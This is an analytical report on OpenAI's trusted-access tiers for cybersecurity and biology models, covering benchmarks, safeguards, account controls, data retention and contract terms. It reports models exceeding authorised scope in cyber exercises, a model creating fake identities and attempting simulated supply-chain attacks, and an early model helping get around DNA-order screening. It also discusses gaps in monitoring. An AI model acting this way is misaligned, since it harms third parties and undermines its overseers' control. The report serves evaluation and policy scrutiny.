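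Astra shows that a model can get a perfect score on one test of scope and still commit serious violations in another. At its launch, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, against 0% for Astra. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that Astra's safety report also describes outside evaluations in which the model created fake identities and attempted simulated supply chain attacks, where an attacker slips malicious code into software that other programs depend on.

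GPT-6 Cyber has had further training since then and might do better in those evaluations. Running them on the new model would show whether it does.

Clear instructions haven't always kept models within scope either. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a cyber exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. AISI had asked the models to break into three connected practice environments and retrieve a hidden text. The instructions identified the networks they could attack and named several systems they could not.

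The honeypot result is a reason for customers to prefer GPT-6 Cyber to GPT-5.6-Cyber, but not a reason to run it with an open internet connection. OpenAI recommends that Daybreak users isolate these models from sensitive systems, specify permitted targets, and review what the models do.

### What outside evaluators found

Most outside evidence on ability concerns Astra, the base model, rather than GPT-6 Cyber. It's still relevant because the two models seem close in ability and because approved organisations can also use Astra with reduced refusals.

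Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on three sets of offensive tasks. The largest improvement was on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges built around real systems and grouped by how hard Irregular expected them to be. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra left more than 60% unsolved, so the set can still measure further progress.

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate those of real organisations. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company with weak defences. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10, according to OpenAI.

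AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had solved the range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

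AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so its results are a better guide to what people could do if OpenAI relaxed the safeguards for them than to what an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber could do with Astra. In July, Sol was among the best models in the world for cyber work, and approved individuals can use it with reduced refusals. By December, Astra clearly outperformed Sol on AISI's hardest range, so reducing refusals on Astra for somebody is a much bigger decision than doing so on Sol.

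AISI doesn't appear to have published a test of GPT-6 Cyber itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, doesn't appear to have published results for any of OpenAI's specialised cyber models. CAISI may have tested some privately, but customers wouldn't be able to see those results.

### Which models each tier covers

OpenAI's current help page lists what users get from each model at each level of access. "Standard" in this table covers both people without approval and approved users who have Daybreak switched off.

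| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier supported mainline models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
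| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception applies to organisations that OpenAI has approved for Red. If such an organisation gives an employee only Blue, the employee still gets fewer refusals on Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models. The employee gets fewer refusals on the GPT-6.2 models only if the organisation enables Red.

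Blue reduces refusals on older or smaller models, while the strongest models require Red. A model's name doesn't reliably indicate its tier, because GPT-6 Sol is in Blue but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol are not. OpenAI doesn't explain why on the help page, but it probably wants to know more about anyone who uses its most capable models with fewer restrictions, whether or not it trained those models for security work.

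In August, OpenAI introduced Blue as the tier for its frontier general-purpose models and Red for specialised ones. Red now also covers the best general-purpose models, so the division depends more on how capable a model is than on what OpenAI trained it for.

A Blue member who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol gets a newer model that blocks more of their work, so they have to choose between the latest model and reduced refusals. Organisations can apply for Red to avoid this choice, but individuals can't. Independent researchers will therefore fall further behind with each release unless OpenAI moves older models down into Blue as newer ones arrive. That is plausible, because OpenAI did something similar with reverse engineering in the spring.

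OpenAI also offers access through early testing of Astra for defensive work. When it launched GPT-6 Cyber, it said it was extending this testing, through Blue, to more organisations and to individual researchers. The help page still lists standard safeguards for Astra under Blue, so the testing appears to be arranged for selected users rather than included with the tier.

People without approval can still use OpenAI's models with standard safeguards. OpenAI lists threat modelling (working out how somebody might attack a system), secure code review and patching among the main uses for these models. Blue is for people who also need to sort through reported flaws, analyse malware or respond to a break-in. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into new flaws.

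The specialised models don't last long. OpenAI will remove the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after introducing it, and advises customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. A company that builds its testing around one of these models will probably need to repeat its own checks about twice a year.

Approval also has no effect until someone turns on the access. An organisation's administrator first has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects. In the Codex app, the user then turns on a switch, which is off by default, before making a request. Developers who use the API choose the tier and the model separately, so selecting Daybreak Red doesn't switch them to GPT-6 Cyber. These steps are fiddly, but they mean an approved employee doesn't have to use a more permissive model for ordinary programming. A newly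 approved researcher who keeps getting refusals may not have turned on the switch.

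## What approval changes in biology: GPT-Rosalind and the tier for mainline models

OpenAI offers approved biology organisations two kinds of access. Trusted Access for Biology Research lets them use mainline models for biological work, and the GPT-Rosalind program gives them a specialised model that OpenAI presents as better at science. The early cyber models, by contrast, were promoted mainly as refusing less. GPT-Rosalind also refuses less, and in the version OpenAI released in June 2026, this was probably a bigger change than the improvement in its scientific ability.

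### What the mainline tier unlocks

The approved uses are broad. OpenAI's application form lists vaccine and drug development, genomics, public-health work, biosafety, regulatory paperwork, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", the research investors do before putting money into a biotechnology company. Each organisation may use the program only for the activities in its own approved application.

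The form doesn't describe how the models will behave differently after approval. For cybersecurity, OpenAI lists the safeguards that apply to each model at each tier. The biology form names no models, gives no examples of requests that approval would unblock, and doesn't state whether OpenAI changes the classifiers, the refusals or both. An organisation therefore has to accept the program's reporting duties and legal liabilities without knowing how much more help it will get.

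OpenAI would probably relax the classifiers for an approved organisation. It can do this for one customer without training another model, and already does for Daybreak Blue members. The help the organisation gets would then depend on what the model itself refuses. In cybersecurity, relaxing the classifiers made almost no difference to the most advanced requests. Biology may be similar, though approval could still help a virologist whose ordinary questions keep triggering a classifier.

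Relaxing classifiers can also expose faults in the model that the classifiers had hidden. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an agent tries to get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier models refused every such request even with their biology classifiers off, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that the same help could work with a harmful sequence.

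Throughout testing, the classifiers blocked every request to the versions with full safeguards. An ordinary user would never have noticed the fault, but an organisation with its classifiers off could have received a model that complied with these requests. Before releasing the model on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The fault shows why OpenAI should repeat such tests for each new model it adds to the tier.

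### GPT-Rosalind refuses less too

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the June version, by training GPT-5.5 further on life-sciences data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model is "trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", and vetting is the main safeguard. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer while a mainline model is writing it.

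Approved customers therefore avoided both the model's own refusals and the real-time blocking. In this respect, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is more like GPT-5.5-Cyber than like a mainline model with relaxed classifiers.

It still refuses malicious requests that would "meaningfully enable biological weaponization". It also keeps GPT-5.5's cyber limits and declines to help with stealing passwords or deploying malware, so a laboratory can't use its biology approval to get around the cyber program.

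The biological limit leaves a lot to interpretation. Suppose a developer of DNA screening software asks GPT-Rosalind for disguised versions of a known toxin to test whether the software catches them. Microsoft researchers did similar work to find and fix gaps in existing systems, but somebody planning to order the toxin could make the same request. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-Rosalind should fulfill it. The company also doesn't appear to have published a biological counterpart to its cyber completion rate, so outsiders can't tell how much less often the model refuses.

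According to OpenAI's help page, the safeguards now depend on which of GPT-Rosalind's two tiers a customer is in. Discovery customers use the existing 5.5 model for everyday work such as reading papers, analysing data, writing code and planning experiments. They have separate safeguards from customers in the Research tier, which is for frontier biological work, and are monitored more strictly. Research customers can use their own version of 5.5 and, if OpenAI has approved them for it, the newer GPT-6 Rosalind.

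| Access | Models | What OpenAI has disclosed about biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No special approval | Mainline | Refusal training and real-time blocking |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline | No published list of what changes |
| Rosalind Discovery | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Separate safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research |
| Rosalind Research | GPT-Rosalind-5.5; GPT-6 Rosalind for a limited group | The 5.5 model launched with fewer refusals and no real-time blocking |

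### The first tests, in April

OpenAI reported that the first GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research work such as searching databases and designing protocols. It reported the largest gain on CloningQA, in which a model has to design the DNA and enzymes for a molecular cloning experiment. These experiments copy a piece of DNA, often inside bacteria.

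GPT-Rosalind scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on BixBench, which tests biological data analysis. The scores were 75.1% and 73.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

In a third test, OpenAI compared the model's results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies, supplied unpublished RNA sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model had to predict what sequences would do and then generate new ones. The best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for generation.

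The model's 84th-percentile score was the best of ten submissions. The highest of ten randomly chosen human scores would land at about the 91st percentile on average, so this result doesn't show that a typical submission from the model beat a typical expert. It may still have done so, particularly if the ten submissions were much alike, but OpenAI didn't report their average score.

A laboratory that can cheaply test ten RNA designs can judge by the best submission, because it doesn't mind if the other nine fail. If a team can afford to test only one design, it needs to know how good the first answer usually is.

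### The June version against GPT-5.5

The June comparison is more informative because OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 against the model it was built from. The first three tests in the table measure usefulness, and OpenAI uses the others to assess risk.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MedChemBench** | Read chemical structures, predict how compounds will behave as drugs, and choose and plan how to make them | 27.5% | 25.1% |
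| **GeneBench** | Plan and carry out a long analysis of genetic or other biological data, correcting problems on the way | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| **LabWorkBench** | Link changes in a real laboratory procedure to their results | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| **TroubleshootingBench** | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure that an expert has used | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| **ProtocolQA** | Work out how to fix a well-known published procedure that contains a serious error | 36.4% | 37.3% |
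| **Virology troubleshooting** | Choose all the likely causes and fixes for a failed virus experiment | 51.2% | 53.7% |

The gains in medicinal chemistry and genomics are small. On a test with 100 questions, 1.2 percentage points would be about one extra correct answer. OpenAI gave no margins of error, but it wrote that GPT-Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, so it apparently counted the 0.9-point deficit on ProtocolQA as a tie. The 1.2-point lead on GeneBench should also count as a tie.

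GPT-Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens on GeneBench, a real saving for a laboratory that runs many analyses. OpenAI's product page combines this saving with the change in score to advertise a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on the benchmark. That is a reasonable measure of value for money, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the model is about 50% better at genomics. Its score is only slightly higher, and it still fails almost four in five of the tasks.

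The improvement in practical laboratory work is harder to dismiss. LabWorkBench uses private data that the model can't have seen in training. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote 156 questions about 52 procedures, introducing realistic errors such as poor mixing technique. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer and scored 49.6%.

This is also the kind of knowledge OpenAI thinks a novice would lack when trying to make a biological weapon. GPT-Rosalind therefore improved most at a skill that helps honest laboratories but could also help someone make a weapon, which is a decent argument for restricting the model.

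But OpenAI didn't train the model specifically in virology or in making biological threats, and its virology score fell slightly. That is reassuring for safety but a slight drawback for a biodefense program whose partners study viruses. GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model, scored 55.3% on the virology test, so a team working on an outbreak might have done better with it if it answered their questions.

OpenAI also tested for more advanced design abilities. In one test, the models were given five very similar proteins that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, rated as likely to attach to a target. Only one did. GPT-Rosalind scored 3.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, below OpenAI's 50% threshold for concern. In another test, the models had to design DNA that would attract proteins controlling gene activity. Both beat a free design tool about 14% of the time, against a threshold of 80%.

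### A larger gain on everyday research tasks

The best evidence for the specialised model comes from LifeSciBench. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 tasks that 173 scientists wrote from experience in the drug industry. A task might require a model to reconcile conflicting results or choose the next experiment, and more than half include material such as figures, tables or sequence files. A model earns points on each task under a detailed marking scheme and passes with at least 70%.

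GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the 750 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, a difference of about 78 tasks. This lead is much more convincing than those in chemistry and genomics. GPT-Rosalind did especially well on translation, working out what laboratory findings imply for patients, where it passed 57.7% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 36.8%.

GPT-Rosalind scored lower on tasks that required more exact work. It passed 45.1% of text-only tasks, but 28.1% of those with files or web links. It passed 24.0% of tasks that required a sequence or molecular structure as the answer, and 14.8% of those that required a number. A biologist could reasonably use it to criticise an experimental plan, but would have to check any DNA sequence it produced carefully before ordering it.

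Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published quite different LifeSciBench results, 63.4% for GPT-Rosalind and 58.8% for GPT-5.5. It labelled both sets as pass rates and didn't explain the change. OpenAI said the benchmark covered six kinds of work in early June and seven by the middle of the month, so it had probably revised the tasks or the marking. The specialised model leads by 4.6 points in the earlier set and 10.4 in the later one.

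As with the cyber models, some of the lead could come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. OpenAI didn't report how many of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals.

OpenAI acknowledges that LifeSciBench doesn't measure whether a laboratory makes discoveries faster. The benchmark's tasks come from the drug industry rather than biodefense. Many of the skills overlap, but a high score doesn't establish that the model can help detect an outbreak.

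### Mainline models have caught up

GPT-5.5 became an outdated comparison on 9 July, when OpenAI published the safety report for the GPT-5.6 models, about five weeks after the one for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) gave an early sign of how quickly the mainline models were improving. GeneBench-Pro, a harder successor to GeneBench, has 129 problems. OpenAI simulated the data so it would know the correct answers, then added the kinds of flaws found in real data. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% at its highest reasoning level, which was higher than GPT-Rosalind's score on the easier benchmark a few weeks before.

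The GPT-6 generation brought a bigger jump in medicinal chemistry. On 20 November, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced a public MedChemBench, with 99 questions drawn from 117 papers and patents. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026).

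These scores include partial credit, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-Rosalind's 27.5% in June. Still, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 25 points, far more than the 2.4 points that OpenAI's specialised training had added to GPT-5.5 on the June test.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), described one question that required assembling a molecule with an 18-atom ring. GPT-6 Astra was right in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol built a 15-atom ring and was wrong every time. Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for molecular structures, but only about half the credit for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties.

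That weakness matters because much of the difficulty in drug research is in choosing compounds. In another question, about possible cancer drugs, one compound worked at a lower dose, while another entered cells more easily and lasted longer in a liver-enzyme test. A chemist would have to decide which advantage mattered more. OpenAI cautioned that the benchmark doesn't establish whether a model can discover drugs, and that some of the published material may have been in the models' training data.

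OpenAI has also tested its general models on more than question-and-answer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, reported that GPT-6 models had designed proteins using reasoning and code. Across five targets, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs attached as intended. This ability is notable in general-purpose models, though specialised design programs have had it for years.

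Other recent tests of mainline models cover much of the same ground as GPT-Rosalind's. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks involving raw laboratory data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) drew attention to Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Bio-Probe uses 21 results that seven academics haven't yet made public.

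So Astra is probably better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for most ordinary research. Discovery customers have passed OpenAI's vetting to use a specialised model built on GPT-5.5, yet a paying customer with no special approval can use GPT-6.2 Astra. The older model still costs less and may refuse fewer requests.

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind to its most trusted customers. It published the model's safety report, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on 30 October. OpenAI again tested medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, but replaced the two design tests from June with four others, including the SHP2 protein task it had used for Astra and one on how coronaviruses enter cells. This suggests that OpenAI was looking more closely for abilities that would help experts as well as novices.

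GPT-6 Rosalind is available only to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier. They can use it for long tasks in ChatGPT's Work section and in Codex, but not for ordinary chat. API access requires separate approval. In large organisations' workspaces, the model is off for the first two weeks unless an administrator turns it on.

A laboratory deciding whether to apply should compare GPT-6 Rosalind with Astra, which it could use without applying, by running both on its own work. A large lead over GPT-5.5 would be little evidence that the new model is worth the extra money.

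### What biologists can do without approval

Biologists without approval can use OpenAI's tools as well as its models. The Life Sciences Research plugin, free to all users since April, connects Codex to more than 50 databases and research tools. In June, OpenAI opened a second plugin to all Codex users. It helps with sequencing data, for example by checking the quality of RNA measurements and discarding cells with unreliable data. Rosalind Workbench also works without access to GPT-Rosalind. It puts such tools in one place, along with viewers for sequences and protein structures.

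OpenAI demonstrated the tools by analysing fragments of tumour DNA from patients' blood. The system identified a mutation in KRAS, a gene often involved in cancer, then found information about drugs that target it and showed where such a drug attaches to the protein. OpenAI used GPT-Rosalind for the demonstration, but researchers without approval can run the plugins with a mainline model, so much of the specialised help is already public.

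The restrictions start to matter when the work involves pathogens or dual-use techniques, where OpenAI has given ordinary users only cautious answers since 2025. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including the cheapest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so a user can't avoid the stricter rules by choosing a smaller model from that family. Astra was stricter still, refusing more of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and also more harmless ones.

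SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes BioTIER, a benchmark of 542 prompts in three groups: the most dangerous topics, which models should restrict; potentially risky topics, which SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to ask about; and harmless biology, which models should answer questions about. Trusted access is supposed to let verified researchers get answers to questions in the second group.

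SecureBio now repeats the test regularly because a model's refusals can change after its release. Most models' results were steady between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. A biologist might therefore get answers from a model that refused them a month earlier, without any change in their approval.

### What the restriction on GPT-Rosalind protects

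Anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would now have a more capable alternative in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio found that an early version of Astra scored about 61% on its virology test with the biology classifiers off, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. The score counts only the questions the model answered, so it measures the model's knowledge, not how much of it an ordinary user can get. The public already has access to a model with that knowledge, but safeguards withhold some of it.

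The restriction on GPT-Rosalind therefore mostly controls who gets the answers, not who has access to a model capable of producing them. It works only as long as the safeguards on mainline models hold. If people found a reliable way around those safeguards, a malicious user could use Astra and would have little reason to go through OpenAI's vetting or steal an approved laboratory's account.

As long as the safeguards hold, an account with access to GPT-Rosalind is valuable because its user can get detailed laboratory help that a mainline model would refuse to give or a classifier would block. Each time OpenAI makes the mainline safeguards stricter, such an account becomes more useful, both to honest scientists and to criminals who steal one. OpenAI therefore has good reason to keep vetting people for the less restricted version, even if its scientific scores are no longer impressive.

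There is much less reason to restrict the scientific improvements themselves. OpenAI could offer everyone a version of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with the same refusals and real-time blocking as GPT-5.5. Cancer researchers and chemists could then use it without proving that their institution has an insider-threat lead. The strongest objection is that the model is better at laboratory troubleshooting, but OpenAI already releases High-rated models with that kind of skill, including Astra, behind safeguards.

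OpenAI may prefer not to maintain another version of an ageing model, which would be reasonable, but it should at least tell biologists what approval gets them. It could measure this by giving SecureBio's middle group of prompts to a mainline model with and without Trusted Access for Biology Research, and to GPT-Rosalind in both tiers, then publishing the four completion rates.

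## Which controls remain after approval

OpenAI's models refuse fewer requests from approved customers, so preventing misuse depends more on other controls. In cybersecurity, OpenAI runs many of these itself, including security keys, access settings and network restrictions. In biology, it leaves more of them to the customer's institution.

### Signing in

Individual members of the cyber program must turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security. This setting disables passwords, log-in codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary account recovery by email. Members instead register two safer ways to sign in, at least one of which must be a physical security key. Existing members have needed a key since 1 October 2026.

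The key holds a secret that never leaves the device. At each log-in, it uses the secret to answer a challenge, and the answer works only on the genuine website, so a fake OpenAI page that tricks someone into typing a password still gets nothing useful from the key. OpenAI doesn't accept a credential saved on a phone or in a password manager instead, and it checks each key's model when a member registers it.

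A thief could also pretend to be a member who has lost their key. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the account, so a thief can't talk them into doing it. Anyone who uses a recovery key has to wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice. The drawback is that a member who loses every key may lose the account for good.

The key only protects the log-in. It doesn't stop malware on a member's computer from using the account after the member has signed in, or prevent the member from misusing the account. Members who turn off the extra security can lose Daybreak access and must then verify their identity again and go through another review.

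Organisations follow different rules. In May, OpenAI let them attest that their single sign-on (one company log-in for many services) resists phishing. In its request form for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI required applicants to protect their systems against account compromise but didn't name a method. It could reasonably ask for phishing-resistant sign-in there too, because a stolen GPT-Rosalind account gives a thief laboratory help that isn't available from mainline models, and security keys cost little compared with most laboratory equipment.

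### Turning the access on

Daybreak is off by default, so most people at an approved company keep the standard safeguards. In the API, only an organisation owner, not a project owner, can enable it, one project at a time. OpenAI also excludes each organisation's default project, so a company has to set up a separate one for security work.

OpenAI recently made the API's default stricter. With earlier models, a program in an enabled project got the highest available tier unless it requested a different one. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a program that doesn't specify a tier gets standard refusals. This should keep companies from running ordinary software with reduced refusals when a programmer leaves out the setting.

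Institutions that use GPT-Rosalind control access through staff roles. OpenAI tells administrators of Enterprise workspaces to leave the model off for ordinary members and turn it on for a group of approved users. But a user with several roles has access if the model is on in any of them. A researcher who leaves a sensitive project could therefore keep access to the model through a second role that nobody checked.

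These settings reduce the number of accounts worth stealing and of employees who could misuse the model. They do little once a thief controls an enabled account, because the thief can use the switch as easily as the account's owner can.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires an organisation's API requests to come from an internet address on an approved list. A stolen API key, the password-like code that a program uses to reach the model, won't work from the thief's own computer. The thief would need to send requests through the organisation's network, which is harder but not impossible for someone who has already broken in. An employee at the office passes the check automatically. OpenAI's help pages list this requirement only for GPT-6 Cyber, not for the older cyber models or GPT-Rosalind.

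### What OpenAI stores and who can read it

By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These logs can include the customer's requests and the model's answers. Some customers can't accept this because their data is too sensitive. For example, a company investigating a break-in may be handling stolen passwords, and a drug company may be working on an unpatented compound.

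Eligible customers can ask for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their requests and answers. Neither Daybreak approval nor GPT-Rosalind approval includes it. There are also arrangements in between:

| Arrangement | What happens to the customer's content | What OpenAI's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| **Default** | OpenAI may keep it in logs for up to 30 days | They may review it |
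| **Zero Data Retention** | OpenAI doesn't keep it | No content |
| **Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing** | The customer stores it | The type and severity of an alert |
| **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing** | OpenAI stores it in encrypted logs | No content, unless the law requires a review |
| **Safety Retention** | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | They may review the flagged content |

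(OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review under all of these.)

Under Zero Data Retention alone, OpenAI's automatic checks assess each interaction separately, so they can miss someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking steps. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August, looks for patterns across related interactions, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It can also look for signs of problems with the model itself, such as continuing to act after the user has told it to stop.

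When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it was, and uses this to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and can show OpenAI the content to appeal. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber with Zero Data Retention must set up this system first.

This should work well against a stolen account or a dishonest employee, because the customer has the evidence and wants to stop the misuse. It is much weaker against a dishonest customer. An alert about a serious exploit chain might come from an authorised penetration test or a real attack, and OpenAI would have to ask the customer which it was. OpenAI didn't explain in the August announcement what would happen if a customer deleted or altered the records on its own servers.

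Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Anthropic can examine the retained content when an alert is ambiguous, but retention also creates a second copy of the customer's secrets. OpenAI's arrangement is probably better for a hospital looking for flaws in its own network, but there is a good case for keeping the logs when a small, little-known company uses a model that OpenAI rates Critical.

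After approving a customer, OpenAI can still withdraw Zero Data Retention from that customer for particular models. Under Safety Retention, it can also have people read flagged content if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. But it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would warn a criminal customer as well as an honest one.

The monitoring terms are less detailed for biology. OpenAI tells GPT-Rosalind customers to confirm their data protections before they add research data, and the enterprise privacy arrangements don't automatically cover laboratories on the free Academic Plan. Monitoring Discovery customers more strictly makes sense if the extra review for the Research tier is thorough. But OpenAI hasn't described what the stricter monitoring involves, so it is hard to judge how much of it Research customers avoid.

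### What customers agree to

Organisations in the cyber program accept a contract called the Participant Addendum. They may give access only to their own personnel with a valid need, must keep their application answers up to date, and must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect unauthorised use.

They also accept the Cyber Abuse Policy, which prohibits unauthorised access, theft of credentials or data, destructive malware, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and help for sanctioned groups. The policy allows malware analysis, responsible disclosure of flaws and authorised testing.

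OpenAI usually can't check whether a user is authorised to test a system, so the policy won't stop a penetration tester with permission to test a client's website from also attacking the client's supplier. But the policy makes clear that this breaks the rules, and it lets OpenAI close the account without a refund.

The addendum also gives the customer a financial reason to supervise its staff. If an employee uses the customer's access to break into someone else's network and OpenAI has to pay the victim damages, the customer must cover those damages and OpenAI's legal costs. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

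Holding the customer responsible is less clearly fair when the model causes the harm. The customer is responsible for "all activities that occur using the Approved Access Credentials". On a plain reading, this includes the model attacking the wrong system against its instructions. GPT-6 Cyber rarely did that in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI trained the model and knows far more than its customers about when it might. A customer that isolated the model and set a clear target has a reasonable argument that OpenAI should share the cost.

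Government bodies accept extra terms. They may use the program for defensive work on an approved mission but not for offensive operations, and contractors may use it only to support that mission. Some government agencies have legal authority to break into other people's systems, but OpenAI's terms would still bar them from using the program to do so.

OpenAI's contract for Trusted Access for Biology Research includes similar rights to suspend access and recover costs, but it doesn't expressly remove the usual liability limits. The cost-recovery clause also refers to "Approved Access Credentials", a term that the cyber contract defines but this one doesn't. OpenAI seems to have reused the clause without fully adapting it.

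The financial threat is less useful in biology than in cybersecurity. No laboratory could pay for the damage from an epidemic, while a company can often pay for the damage from one break-in. Someone willing to start an epidemic also wouldn't be deterred by having to pay legal fees.

### What approved users still can't do

After approval, OpenAI's systems may still stop or slow a user's request or send it to a different model, and the model itself may decline to help. OpenAI warns that both can happen even in Daybreak Red. Customers can report a mistaken block to support, but they must describe the task without secrets or target details.

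In May, OpenAI said it would still block credential theft, stealth, persistence (staying in a system after breaking in), malware deployment and attacks on third parties for GPT-5.5 users with trusted access. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write the cookie-reading program, OpenAI seems to have moved part of this list from what its systems block to what its contract forbids, at least for Red customers. OpenAI therefore has to catch misuse after the model has answered more often than before.

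In biology, OpenAI's block on weapons-related answers can stop an openly malicious request but can't reliably stop someone who asks for each step as part of a believable vaccine project.

Safeguards also fail for reasons unrelated to the customer, as the fault in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI now advises customers to test the boundaries of their isolated environments regularly, but does not make this a condition of access.

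### Who may build tools for other people

OpenAI's *Business Terms* normally allow customers to build its models into their own products and offer these to the public. OpenAI restricts this right in both fields, which is awkward for Rosalind Biodefense because it aims to help developers make tools for others.

| Access | May a customer offer outsiders a service that uses the model? |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary API access** | Yes |
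| **Daybreak** | No, except through the partner program or with OpenAI's written consent |
| **GPT-Rosalind** | No |
| **Trusted Access for Biology Research** | The contract has no explicit ban, but customers may do only the research in their approved application |
| **Rosalind Biodefense** | OpenAI has published no separate rule |

The exception is fairly clear in cybersecurity. In an article about the August expansion, Fame Systems (2026) listed IBM, Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners that can use the models in their own products and client projects, so a security company outside the partner program knows whom to ask.

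OpenAI gives biodefense developers two instructions that are hard to reconcile. On the application page, it asks for projects "licensed or distributed for maximal public benefit and sharing". But its internal-use rule for GPT-Rosalind covers products, agents and services, and the help page lists no exception for sponsored developers.

Both instructions can hold if the developer shares what it makes with GPT-Rosalind without sharing the model. There are several ways to do this:

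- **Ship the tool without the model.** A team could use GPT-Rosalind to write and test outbreak-forecasting software, then publish software that runs without it.
- **Let each recipient use its own access.** A national laboratory could connect the tool to its own approved account. A small DNA supplier without approval couldn't.
- **Train a smaller model on GPT-Rosalind's answers.** The 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement generally bars customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI. A program that only screens DNA orders probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but a developer would be wise to get that in writing.
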